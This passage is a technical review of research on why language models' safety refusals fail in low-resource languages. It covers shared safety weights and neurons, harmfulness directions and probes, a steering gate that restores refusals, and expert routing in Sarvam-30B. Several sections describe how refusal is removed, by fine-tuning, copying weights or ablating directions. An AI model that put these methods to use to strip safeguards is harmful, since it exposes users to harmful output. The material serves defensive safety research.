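Here $\theta$ is the weight, $\nabla_{\theta} \mathcal{L}(x)$ is how fast the loss on example $x$ changes with $\theta$, and the score is an average over examples. For each language, the researchers kept the 20% of weights with the highest scores and measured how much these sets overlap. The table shows how much each language's set overlaps with the set for the fine-tuning language in Qwen. Random sets would overlap by 20%.

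| Fine-tuned in | English | Italian | Chinese | Bengali | Arabic | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 90.5% | 71.4% | 67.7% | 61.5% | 36.2% |
| Italian | 83.4% | 100% | 83.3% | 58.0% | 54.3% | 36.1% |
| Chinese | 69.7% | 84.6% | 100% | 50.4% | 50.4% | 36.9% |

Here too the method makes agreement more likely, because the first factor in the score, the weight's change, comes from a single fine-tuned model and so is identical for every language in a row. The last column helps to correct for this by using the same weight changes with harmless instructions, where the overlap is only about 36%. Harmful examples in two languages therefore rely on many of the same changed weights, though the overlap is smaller for Bengali and Arabic than for Italian. In Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning in English gave an overlap of 98.9% with every other language tested. Poppi and colleagues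 suggest that this reflects the English-leaning concept space that Wendler and colleagues described.

The shared weights also have a causal effect. When Poppi and colleagues copied only the weights common to all the languages from the fine-tuned Qwen into the original, harmful answers in Bengali rose from 9% to 30%. The same method worked on a version of Llama that other developers had adapted to Turkish, a language that had not been used to select the weights.

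A further experiment suggests that these weights do not hold the model's knowledge of harm. When the researchers froze the shared weights and fine-tuned again, the model became just as harmful through changes to a completely different set, so the first set was not the only route to undoing refusal. Zhao and colleagues had also found that training a model to comply hardly changed how strongly its activations marked a request as harmful. The damage that spreads between languages therefore most likely weakens refusal and leaves recognition of harm largely unchanged.

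This could also explain why removing safety training in English removes it in nearly every language, while adding safety training in English has much less effect in Yoruba. If a model must recognise harm and then act on it to refuse, and languages share the second step, breaking that step stops refusals in every language. Strengthening it doesn't help a language in which too little of the harm signal reaches that step.

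Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for the shared part more directly. They define a neuron as a single row or column in one of the matrices of an attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. They ranked neurons by how much switching each one off changed the model's output. For each language, they kept the neurons in the top 3% on harmful requests paired with refusals, then dropped any that were also in the top 3% on ordinary requests paired with normal answers. Over 90% of the ordinary set also appeared in the harmful one, so only a few neurons in every thousand remained. A language's shared safety neurons are the remaining ones it has in common with English.

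In Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, switching off each language's safety neurons raised the rate of harmful answers by 26 to 37 percentage points, averaged over all languages. Switching off only the neurons shared with English raised it by 6 to 12 points in the other languages, and switching off random neurons had little effect. The rise from the shared neurons was between a sixth and a little over a third of the rise from the full sets. These fractions are rough because the averages cover different languages, but a large part of the effect seems to come from neurons not shared with English. The results therefore don't support Zhang and colleagues' claims that the two rises are comparable and that other languages depend strictly on the English-aligned neurons.

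The harmful set also pairs harmful requests with refusals, so the method can't distinguish neurons that respond to the request from neurons that help produce the refusal. The averages for languages other than English are a poor guide to low-resource languages because they combine higher-resource languages such as Chinese and Korean with Bengali and Nepali.

A model may also use the same weights to write harmful answers in different languages. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used prompts from AdvBench to identify weights that help a model produce harmful text but matter little for ordinary tasks. Setting these weights to zero sharply reduced harmful answers, though they make up only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model. To test whether this also worked in other languages, they translated a separate set of harmful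 requests into nine languages, including three low-resource ones, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The table shows an automatic harmfulness score from 0 to 1, which is high only if the model complies with the request and gives a specific answer.

| Model | English: before | English: after | Low-resource: before | Low-resource: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 | 0.004 | 0.107 | 0.007 |
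| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.088 | 0.011 | 0.077 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.095 | 0.013 | 0.081 | 0.026 |

Scores fell in every language after pruning. In Llama, the relative fall was larger in the low-resource languages than in English (93% against 85%). In the larger Qwen model it was smaller (68% against 86%), and Swahili had the highest score of any language after pruning. All the scores were low before pruning, so these percentages rest on small absolute changes. The pruned models also refused more often in general, so some of the fall could reflect extra refusals rather than a lost ability to write harmful text.

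Orgad and colleagues distinguish this ability from recognising harm. In English, pruned models could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, once the researchers bypassed the models' increased tendency to refuse. Writing harmful answers, refusing, detecting harm and explaining it also relied on largely different weights. The results from translated prompts therefore show that languages share weights for producing harmful answers, but not whether they share the means of recognising harmful requests.

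### Features that change their meaning

A finer-grained method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally each direction, or feature, represents one recognisable thing, such as a topic or the start of a refusal. If a feature for refusal in English also marked refusal in Japanese, that would be more detailed evidence of a shared representation than a single averaged direction can provide.

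In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, many features associated with refusal in English are not associated with it in Japanese, Dutch and Spanish. One feature predicts refusal in English but compliance in Japanese. Taken at face value, this is evidence against all but the weakest claim, at least for refusal, since a reading of that feature learned in English would give the wrong prediction in Japanese.

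But the dictionary holds about 16,000 features, and the one that reverses has a p-value of 0.014 in English. Even if no feature were connected with refusal, up to 800 would pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance. Those features would then seem to lose their meaning in another language, though they never had any connection with refusal. The labels are also uncertain, because an automatic judge saw only the first 30 tokens of each answer, and a polite Japanese refusal might take longer than that to become clear. None of the three languages is low-resource.

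Testing the English features on a second set of English prompts would separate the two explanations. Features that predict refusal only by chance would fail on those prompts too. If the rest still predicted refusal in English but not in Japanese, the change of language would be the likely cause.

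## The evidence that harm is recognised but refusal does not follow

A model may encode harm in a form that several languages share, yet use that information to refuse more reliably in some languages than in others. Two studies from 2026 argue that this explains much of the failure to refuse outside English. Aziz and colleagues studied three ordinary chat models in 23 languages, and Kompella and Mahajan studied a reasoning model built for Indian languages. Both conclude that models detect the harm in many of the requests they answer. There is good evidence that the models detect harm to some extent in other languages, but it is less clear that they detect it as strongly as in English.

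### Refusal rates in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues gave the extended PolyRefuse prompts to Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge which answers were refusals. On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones. The table shows the refusal rates for harmful prompts in English and the low-resource languages, with the rates for harmless prompts in brackets.

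| Language | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% (0.4%) | 97.9% (2.0%) | 92.7% (0.4%) |
| Swahili | 22.9% (9.0%) | 86.2% (1.0%) | 38.6% (0.8%) |
| Amharic | 4.4% (5.4%) | 72.7% (14.4%) | 9.8% (7.0%) |
| Burmese | 29.5% (8.4%) | 54.9% (3.8%) | 40.2% (8.0%) |
| Khmer | 31.1% (7.0%) | 74.3% (5.4%) | 44.8% (5.2%) |
| Sinhala | 41.4% (11.6%) | 67.0% (5.8%) | 40.9% (4.8%) |
| Yoruba | 43.5% (39.8%) | 66.6% (30.4%) | 20.8% (9.8%) |

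The researchers call the failure selective, because the models answer harmful requests while continuing to answer harmless ones. That description fits most of the table, but Qwen refuses harmful and harmless requests at nearly the same rate in Amharic and Yoruba, so its refusal rates there give no evidence that it can tell the two kinds of request apart.

These rates depend somewhat on the judge. The researchers also tried Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier that supports four of the six low-resource languages. In those four, Qwen's average refusal rate on harmless prompts was 21% when judged by Qwen3Guard and 9% when judged by GPT-4o-mini, while the rate on harmful prompts stayed at about 31%. Using Qwen3Guard would therefore halve the difference between the two rates. But GPT-4o-mini is probably the better judge. Human annotators agreed with it on 92.5% of 600 answers, and where they disagreed,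 they mostly thought it had counted too many refusals, and Qwen3Guard counted even more. The annotators relied on machine translations of the answers, so their check isn't fully independent.

### A direction from ten high-resource languages

Aziz and colleagues computed one harmfulness direction from activations at the final prompt token, pooled across the ten high-resource languages. They ablated this direction at each layer in turn and kept the layer where ablation reduced refusal the most, which was layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama. Ablating it there reduced refusal of harmful requests in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. The pooled direction worked better than one computed from English alone in Qwen and Gemma, and about as well in Llama.

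The direction was derived without any low-resource text, yet scores along it separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance even in the weakest low-resource cases. This held even in languages where a model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests. If the models didn't represent harm in Khmer, for example, or represented it in an unrelated way, the scores should fail to separate harmful Khmer requests from harmless ones.

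An AUROC of 0.85 still leaves a lot of overlap between the scores of harmful and harmless requests. If each group's scores are normally distributed, as in the invented example earlier, with means $d$ standard deviations apart, then the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$ and a threshold halfway between the means catches $\Phi(d/2)$ of the harmful requests.

| AUROC | Gap between means, $d$ | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
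|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.5 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.95 | 2.3 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 3.3 | 95% | 5% |

A model with an AUROC of 0.85 has information about harm, but no threshold on the underlying score would give the refusal rates these models reach in English. The harmless prompts come from Alpaca, and Balani and Panda find that separation in Amharic nearly disappears when the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones.

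Aziz and colleagues also found that harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower along the direction than those in high-resource languages, in all three models. Their title calls the failures "action failures", but lower scores with the separation largely preserved fit the score shift described in the earlier comparison. They tested this explanation by adding the direction in increasing amounts. In Qwen, refusal of harmful requests rose in the low-resource languages too, and languages with fewer resources needed more of the direction to reach the highest refusal rate. A score shift would produce this pattern, because a request that starts further below the threshold needs a larger addition to reach it. But the dose curves cover only harmful requests, so they can't show whether adding the same amount would also make the model refuse harmless ones.

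### The gate

To avoid pushing harmless requests towards refusal, Aziz and colleagues built a gate, a small classifier that decides which requests to push. It uses the ten high-resource languages' separate harmfulness directions. The part of an activation that lies in the space these directions span takes ten numbers to describe, written $z(x)$, and logistic regression combines them into one score:

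$$g(x) = w \cdot z(x) + c.$$

The researchers fitted $w$ and $c$ on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from each high-resource language. They then used a few prompts in the target language to set a threshold $\tau$, choosing the value with the best F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful. When the model processes a new request, the intervention changes its activation $x$ according to the gate's decision:

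$$x' = \begin{cases} x + \lambda \hat v & \text{if } g(x) > \tau \\ x - \hat v\,(\hat v \cdot x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat v$ is the pooled direction. The method pushes requests that the gate classifies as harmful towards refusal, and removes the component along $\hat v$ from the others. The size of the push, $\lambda$, is the upper quartile of harmful scores in the high-resource languages minus the lower quartile of harmless ones.

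That is a large push. In the invented model from earlier, harmful English requests score 10 on average and harmless ones score 0, both with a standard deviation of 1.5. The quartiles are then about 11 and −1, so $\lambda$ is 12. A harmful Yoruba request that scored 5 would move to 17, and one that scored 0 would move to 12, still above the English average for harmful requests. If refusal depended only on this score, the model would refuse nearly every request that the gate flagged.

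In a simpler version of the gate that used only the pooled direction, one or two target-language examples per class were often enough to move a badly placed threshold into a useful range. Adjusting the threshold also worked better than computing a new direction from the same few examples. This comparison somewhat favours adjusting the threshold, because a direction with thousands of entries will always be noisy when it is computed from a handful of prompts, and the new directions did improve with more examples. The result shows that the high-resource direction is useful in these languages, but not that it is the best one for them.

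For the main test, the researchers used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language. They also added these examples to the training data for $w$ and $c$, so the method does slightly more than reset a threshold, but the examples make up only 64 of about 4,000 prompts. The table gives averages over the three models and six low-resource languages. CAST and AdaSteer are earlier steering methods, adapted here to use the same data. CAST steers only when a separate condition score passes a threshold, and AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength for each prompt.

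| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| Gate, high-resource data only | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| Gate with 32 target-language examples per class | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

The paper's headline comparison is between the gate, at 54.5 points, and CAST, the best baseline, at 33.6. The unmodified models score 34.0, so CAST brought no improvement on this measure. The gate scores about 20 points higher than the unmodified models, a substantial gain, and raises refusal of harmless requests by fewer than three points.

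With target-language examples, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from 60.1 to 79.6 points in Gemma, from 15.3 to 42.4 in Qwen and from 26.6 to 41.5 in Llama. With only the high-resource threshold, Llama's gap fell to 19.0, probably because the gate removes the direction from every request it classifies as harmless, so a harmful request that it misses loses the little refusal signal it had. In Khmer, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 44.8% to 25.3% with the high-resource threshold but rose to 58.2% with target-language examples. The high-resource threshold was therefore badly placed for Llama in Khmer, as the calibration account predicts.

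A further test used target-language examples from one low-resource language and applied the gate to another. In Gemma, F1 was 0.91 whether or not the two languages matched, which suggests that scores shift by similar amounts in all six languages. In Llama, F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.63 when they differed, below the 0.70 that a gate would get by flagging all 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The idea of one shared harm signal with a misplaced threshold therefore fits Gemma well but Llama much less well.

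Aziz and colleagues report that the intervention doesn't reduce general ability, because accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU hardly changed. This is weak evidence because the models had little ability to lose on this test. Their accuracy was between 23% and 35% before the intervention, and guessing among the four options gives 25%.

### Requests that the models still answered

The remaining failures are probably the most informative part of the study. In each one, either the gate missed the harmful request, or the gate flagged it and the model still answered despite the push toward refusal.

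| Model | Harmful requests flagged | Refused, of those flagged | Still answered, of all harmful | Gate missed, of those answered | Answered despite the push, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 90.6% | 99% | 9.2% | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Qwen | 84.5% | 70% | 37.3% | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| Llama | 67.9% | 61% | 52.0% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen, Amharic only | 83.6% | 38% | 67.8% | 23.2% | 76.8% |

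In Gemma, the push almost always produced a refusal, and nearly all the remaining failures were gate errors. We would expect this result if the scores had shifted and the gate couldn't detect the harm in some requests.

Qwen answered 30% of the requests that the gate had flagged and Llama answered 39%, although the push should have lifted nearly all of them above the level that triggers refusal in English. The worst case is Qwen in Amharic, where refusal of harmful requests rose only from 4.4% to 32.2%. The gate flagged 83.6% of these requests, but Qwen answered most of the flagged ones. Raising the score doesn't help if the fault occurs in a later step, so this is the study's closest example of a true action failure.

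There are at least two other explanations. GPT-4o-mini was told to count garbled text, or text in the wrong language, as a non-refusal unless it clearly declined. Some of Qwen's Amharic "answers" may therefore be nonsense, which would be unsurprising from a model with weak Amharic after a strong push. The push could also be too large. In the dose tests, refusal peaked at a strength that differed between models and resource levels, but the gate sets its strength from high-resource scores and uses it at every resource level.

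Qwen can refuse requests in Amharic, but it is difficult to get it to refuse only the harmful ones. AdaSteer with its original training data raised Qwen's refusal rate to 71.9% on harmful requests, but also to 81.6% on harmless ones.

The cause of failure also differs between languages within one model. In Burmese, 89% of Qwen's remaining failures were requests that the gate missed, compared with 23% in Amharic. A single label such as "action failure" or "recognition failure" therefore doesn't describe Qwen's failures in every language.

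Aziz and colleagues found a similar split on IndoSafety, a set of harmful requests in formal and colloquial Indonesian and in Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Native speakers wrote or edited the requests, so poor translation is less of a concern. The table shows how many requests each model refused.

| Intervention | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 14.9% | 16.2% |
| Gate decides which requests to push | 68.1% | 88.7% | 60.4% |
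| Push on every request | 71.5% | 92.7% | 62.4% |

Qwen and Llama answered about 30% to 40% of requests even when every request got the push. On 1,316 requests about region-specific sensitivities, the gate missed only about 3%, but Qwen answered 39% and Llama 50% despite the push.

A gate that flags every request misses no harmful ones, so the low miss rate alone doesn't prove recognition. Llama's best gate on IndoSafety had a balanced accuracy of 0.713, which is the average of the share of harmful requests it flagged and the share of harmless ones it passed. If this was also the gate used in the intervention, which missed 5.5% of all harmful requests, it must have flagged about half of the harmless ones. The gates were also least accurate on requests involving private information or misleading claims, which contain fewer openly dangerous words than requests about weapons, so the gates may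 be responding to vocabulary as well as harm.

### A strong claim and a weaker one

The first version of the paper states that safety failures in low-resource languages are "not failures to represent harmfulness". According to its abstract, the relevant representation is present and only the calibration of the safety decision fails to transfer. The abstract of a later version makes the much weaker claim that a complete absence of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures.

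The evidence supports the weaker claim, that the models have some information about harm in low-resource languages. AUROC is well above chance in every one of these languages, at least for separating these harmful prompts from ordinary instructions. The stronger claim would require the separation to be about as good as in English and a better threshold to restore most of the missing refusals. Gemma comes close to this, but Qwen and Llama don't, since many of their failures remain after recalibration.

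Faruna makes the stronger kind of claim, that in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa the refusal mechanism is present but fails to activate. The results described earlier fit this claim for Igala but not for Hausa.

### Harm and refusal in Sarvam-30B

Kompella and Mahajan looked for where refusal fails in Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Eighteen of its 19 layers each contain 128 small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them.

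The researchers used 100 pairs of prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Each pair matches a harmful request with a harmless "twin", so differences in topic are less of a problem than with Alpaca. The researchers computed a harmfulness direction for each language from the activations on these prompts. They computed the refusal direction separately, from a later position where the model gives its verdict, by comparing responses that refused with those that complied.

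The harmfulness directions for different languages were most alike in the middle of the network. At layer 11, their cosine similarity was about 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. A probe could identify the language of the text with only 40% accuracy at that layer, compared with 99.6% at layer 1 and 17% by guessing.

Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap between languages is not a failure to detect harm. But their own figures show that the harm signal is weaker in the Indian languages. The difference between harmful and harmless activations had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the others. Multiplying the cosine similarity of 0.90 by the ratio of lengths gives the share of the English difference that an Indian language retains:

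$$0.90 \times \frac{22}{37.4} \approx 0.53, \qquad 0.90 \times \frac{25}{37.4} \approx 0.60.$$

This is far more than the share Oppong and colleagues usually found in African languages, which was under 10%. But a signal only 53% to 60% as strong as in English could shift scores on its own. A probe for harm was also about seven percentage points more accurate in English.

The change in activations that accompanies a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 in absolute value. It also developed late, growing in length from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Refusal and harmfulness aren't completely unrelated, since refusals scored up to 0.95 standard deviations higher along the harmfulness direction than compliant responses. Kompella and Mahajan describe this as a weak signal, but with a gap of that size, a random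 refusal would score higher than a random compliant response about 75% of the time.

If the harm signal led directly to refusal within one pass through the network, adding the harmfulness direction in the middle layers should make refusal more likely at the output. To test this, the researchers added the direction once, at layer 10, and used the logit lens to track the log-probability of a refusal token through the later layers.

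| Layer | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability | +1.70 | +1.62 | +0.62 | −1.31 |

The effect faded and had disappeared by the output. Adding the direction at every generated token instead made the model refuse 65% of the harmful Indian-language requests that it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless requests. A random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests, so the direction itself matters.

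Kompella and Mahajan infer that the model reaches its decision over the course of generation, not in a single pass. This seems plausible for a model that reasons in writing, because each token changed by the added signal becomes part of the input for later tokens. Trouble composing a refusal in Tamil is unlikely to be the main reason the model fails to refuse, because 90% to 95% of its reasoning was in Latin script, apparently mostly English, even for requests in Indian languages. Adding the signal repeatedly works, but this doesn't show whether the original signal was too weak or the model failed to use it, since extra signal could help in both cases.

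### Language-specific experts and a brake on refusal

Kompella and Mahajan suggest that the model may lose the shared signal when it selects experts. For each language, they picked the ten experts at each layer whose use correlated most with harm. They then measured the overlap between two languages by dividing the number of experts in both sets by the number of distinct experts across the two sets. The overlap between English and the Indian languages averaged 0.43 at layer 11, or about six shared experts out of ten. At layer 18 it was 0.03, no higher than the 0.04 expected by chance.

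If English and Tamil send harmful requests through different experts near the output, safety training in English may not reach the experts that matter in Tamil. But the evidence is only correlational, and the last layers handle more language-specific information anyway, as the language probe was back to 96% accuracy there. However, experts that correlated with the category of harm still overlapped at about three times the chance level at layer 18, so not everything about harm becomes language-specific.

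They also measured which parts of the network raise or lower the probability of a refusal. In the last layer, the experts raised it strongly and attention lowered it almost as much. Halving the attention output in that layer made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only one of 35 harmless ones. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 9%. Amplifying the experts worked less well and damaged the model's writing.

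This may be the best evidence for an action failure in either study, because refusals return even though the change comes after the layers where the model registers harm. The evidence would be stronger if the paper showed that attention opposes refusal more in the Indian languages than in English, but it reports only an average over refused requests. Weakening a general opposition to refusal has much the same effect as lowering the threshold for refusal, which would also help if the problem were a score shift.

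This evidence comes mainly from one model. The researchers repeated part of the analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. The late push towards refusal, the opposing attention and the fall in expert overlap all appeared in Qwen too. But they ran Qwen without written reasoning, so these results don't test the claim that refusal forms during generation.

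The samples are also small. The 95% confidence interval for the 65% figure runs from 50% to 78%, which implies around 45 requests. A separate comparison of layers gives 80% for the same layer and strength. Sarvam's developers built it for these Indian languages, while Qwen may have been trained on very little Amharic, so we can infer little about Amharic in Qwen even from good evidence about Tamil in Sarvam.

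### Whether the score measures harm or readiness to refuse

Aziz and colleagues read their direction at the final token of the prompt. This was probably the last token of the chat template, since they used each model's template to generate answers. They also chose the layer where removing the direction reduced refusal most. Researchers usually find refusal directions this way, so the harmfulness score may measure a model's readiness to refuse a request rather than its recognition of harm.

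This objection is serious because Zhao and colleagues found that, at the last template token, harmful requests clustered by whether the model refused them. At that token in Llama 2, the average cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.57 for refused requests and −0.14 for answered ones. Zhao and colleagues criticise earlier studies for assuming that clusters at this position reflect harm.

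A simple calculation shows how far the objection reaches. Suppose that the score recorded only the model's final decision, 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. With a harmful refusal rate $H$ and a harmless refusal rate $N$, a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one with probability $H(1-N)$. Counting ties as half gives

$$\text{AUROC} = H(1-N) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[HN + (1-H)(1-N)\big] = \frac{1 + H - N}{2}.$$

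For Qwen in Amharic, this is $(1 + 0.044 - 0.054)/2$, or about 0.50, which is chance. For Qwen in Swahili, it is 0.57. Aziz and colleagues found separation well above chance even in the weakest cases, so the score must contain information that the final decision does not.

The signal could still be a graded readiness to refuse that usually falls short of the threshold for refusal. But if that readiness is consistently higher for harmful Amharic requests than for harmless ones, the model must be detecting some difference between them. The objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that some information about harm is present, though that information may come partly from vocabulary.

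The objection is a bigger problem for the explanation of the low scores. A low score at the last template token could mean that the model recognised the harm only weakly, or that it recognised the harm fully but lost that information over the template tokens.

The gate's success doesn't settle this either, because the intervention largely bypasses the model's own route from recognising harm to refusing. In the repaired models, an added classifier decides which requests are harmful and an added vector produces the refusals. Zhao and colleagues made Llama 3 refuse even harmless requests just by adding a refusal direction. Restored refusals in Khmer therefore show that a classifier can find information about harm in the activations, but not that the model itself would have judged the request harmful.

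This objection applies less to the Sarvam study, because its harmfulness direction comes from matched prompts and is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. Adding the harmfulness direction also restored refusals, while adding the refusal direction did so in at most one of five attempts. With only five attempts, the contrast is suggestive at best.

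## The evidence that recognition itself weakens

Aziz and colleagues used easy negatives, harmless requests that a probe can partly tell from harmful ones by vocabulary alone. Researchers using hard negatives, which are worded to resemble the harmful requests, find that separation is much worse in languages with little training data, so at least some refusal failures may begin with a failure to recognize harm. Some evidence for this predates the current dispute. In *The Hidden Space of Safety*, Verma and Bharadwaj (2025) compared seven models before and after safety training and found substantial differences between languages in how the models represent toxic and non-toxic text.

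### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Balani and Panda trained probes on English activations and applied them to nine other languages in two conditions. The easy condition pairs 200 harmful requests from AdvBench with 250 harmless instructions from Alpaca. In the hard condition, all 450 prompts come from XSTest.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to find models that refuse harmless requests because of their wording. They wrote 250 safe questions by hand, then changed them as little as possible to make 200 unsafe ones. For example, a question about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) becomes one about killing a person. The safe and unsafe questions are also similar in length. A classifier that uses only prompt length reaches an AUROC of 0.688 in the easy condition and 0.534 in the hard one.

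The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. The chrF column gives a measure of translation quality, explained below.

| Language | Tier | chrF | Qwen: easy | Qwen: hard | Aya: easy | Aya: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 100 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | high | 72.8 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | high | 76.6 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
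| Mandarin | high | 62.4 | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | mid | 67.6 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | mid | 67.7 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | mid | 72.0 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | low | 68.6 | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | low | 61.9 | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | low | 55.5 | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

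With easy negatives, the probe works nearly as well in Swahili as in English. With hard negatives, it still works in the high- and mid-resource languages but loses much of its accuracy in Telugu and Swahili. It barely works in Amharic, where the 95% confidence interval for Qwen (0.496 to 0.601) includes chance.

These values are low enough to affect refusal. By the formula in the previous section, a threshold halfway between the two means would catch 97% of harmful requests in English and flag 3% of harmless ones. In Swahili it would catch 71% and flag 29%, and in Amharic it would catch 54% and flag 46%. If a model had only this information, recalibration could not make it refuse selectively in Amharic.

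In Balani and Panda's results for Qwen, the average falls by tier are 0.003, 0.017, 0.042 and 0.276. Each is 2.5 to 6.6 times that of the tier above, although Balani and Panda describe the increase as about tenfold per tier. The data look more like a break between the three low-resource languages and the rest than a steady gradient.

### Translation quality and tokens per word

A bad translation could produce the same result without any weakness in the model. To check this, Balani and Panda translated the XSTest prompts back into English and computed chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short character sequences the back-translation shares with the original. Languages with lower chrF had larger falls in AUROC (a correlation of −0.75 in Qwen), but without Amharic the correlation is −0.46 and no longer statistically significant.

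Comparing languages with similar chrF is more convincing. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all score about 68, yet Qwen's AUROC falls by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Mandarin and Swahili both score near 62, but AUROC falls by 0.035 in Mandarin and 0.204 in Swahili.

Balani and Panda also computed a partial correlation, which estimates how closely resource tier $t$ follows the fall in AUROC $d$ once translation quality $c$ is held fixed:

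$$r_{td \cdot c} = \frac{r_{td} - r_{tc}\,r_{dc}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{tc}^2)(1 - r_{dc}^2)}}.$$

Numbering the tiers from 1 (high) to 3 (low) gives correlations of 0.81 between tier and fall, −0.58 between tier and chrF, and −0.75 between fall and chrF. The partial correlation between tier and fall, controlling for chrF, is therefore 0.70. The published p-values are 0.038 for Qwen and 0.032 for Aya, but they don't seem to account for the degree of freedom lost by controlling for chrF. Correcting for this raises them to about 0.056 and 0.049. The effect is probably real, but the statistical evidence for it is borderline.

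The number of tokens per word is another possible cause. A tokeniser learns its vocabulary from a sample of text, so it splits words into more pieces if their language is rare in that sample. For each word of the original English prompt, Qwen uses 1.07 tokens in the Mandarin translation, 5.16 in the Amharic and 8.19 in the Telugu. Having more pieces could plausibly weaken a harm signal at the end of a prompt, because the model has to combine their meaning from more positions.

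Languages with more tokens per word tended to have larger falls, with a correlation of 0.59 in Qwen and 0.72 in Aya. When Balani and Panda controlled for tokens per word as well as chrF, the partial correlation for resource tier dropped to 0.28 in Qwen and 0.42 in Aya, and neither was significant. Tokens per word was not significant either after they controlled for tier and chrF.

Nine languages are too few to separate the two causes, since only three are low-resource and two of those also have very high token counts. Even with more languages, controlling for tokenisation could remove part of the effect of resource level. If a tokeniser splits Telugu into many tokens because it was trained on little Telugu, then tokenisation is one of the ways scarce data weakens recognition.

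However, tokenisation can't be the whole explanation. Qwen splits Hindi slightly more finely than Amharic (5.34 tokens per word against 5.16), but its AUROC falls by only 0.069 in Hindi. Telugu has the most tokens per word of any language in the study, but AUROC falls half as much there as it does in Amharic.

### What else changed between the two conditions

The harmful prompts differ between the two conditions, changing from AdvBench instructions to XSTest questions. Balani and Panda also trained a new probe for each condition and read it at a different layer. Any of these changes could contribute to the fall, though the researchers present the conditions as differing only in how well surface form separates the classes. Testing AdvBench against XSTest's safe prompts, and XSTest's unsafe prompts against Alpaca, would show whether the change in harmful prompts or the change in safe prompts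 matters.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, points to a simple flaw in the easy condition. A classifier can separate AdvBench from Alpaca almost perfectly using only final punctuation. Final punctuation usually survives translation, and Balani and Panda don't mention removing it. The punctuation difference might explain why Aya's best layer for easy negatives is layer 3 of 32, where the model has done very little processing.

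If so, the easy results partly measure whether a prompt has a full stop. That supports the warning against easy negatives, but it also means the fall from easy to hard negatives isn't a good measure of lost recognition. The PolyRefuse prompts draw on the same two sources, so the AUROCs that Aziz and colleagues report could have the same problem. But their direction can't be tracking only punctuation, because removing the direction also stops refusals.

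*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) provides one of the missing comparisons, in English. Probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, with final punctuation removed, separated new AdvBench requests from XSTest's safe questions with an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 in five models. Classifiers using only words or character sequences reached 0.976 to 0.987. XSTest's safe prompts are therefore easy to distinguish from AdvBench's harmful ones.

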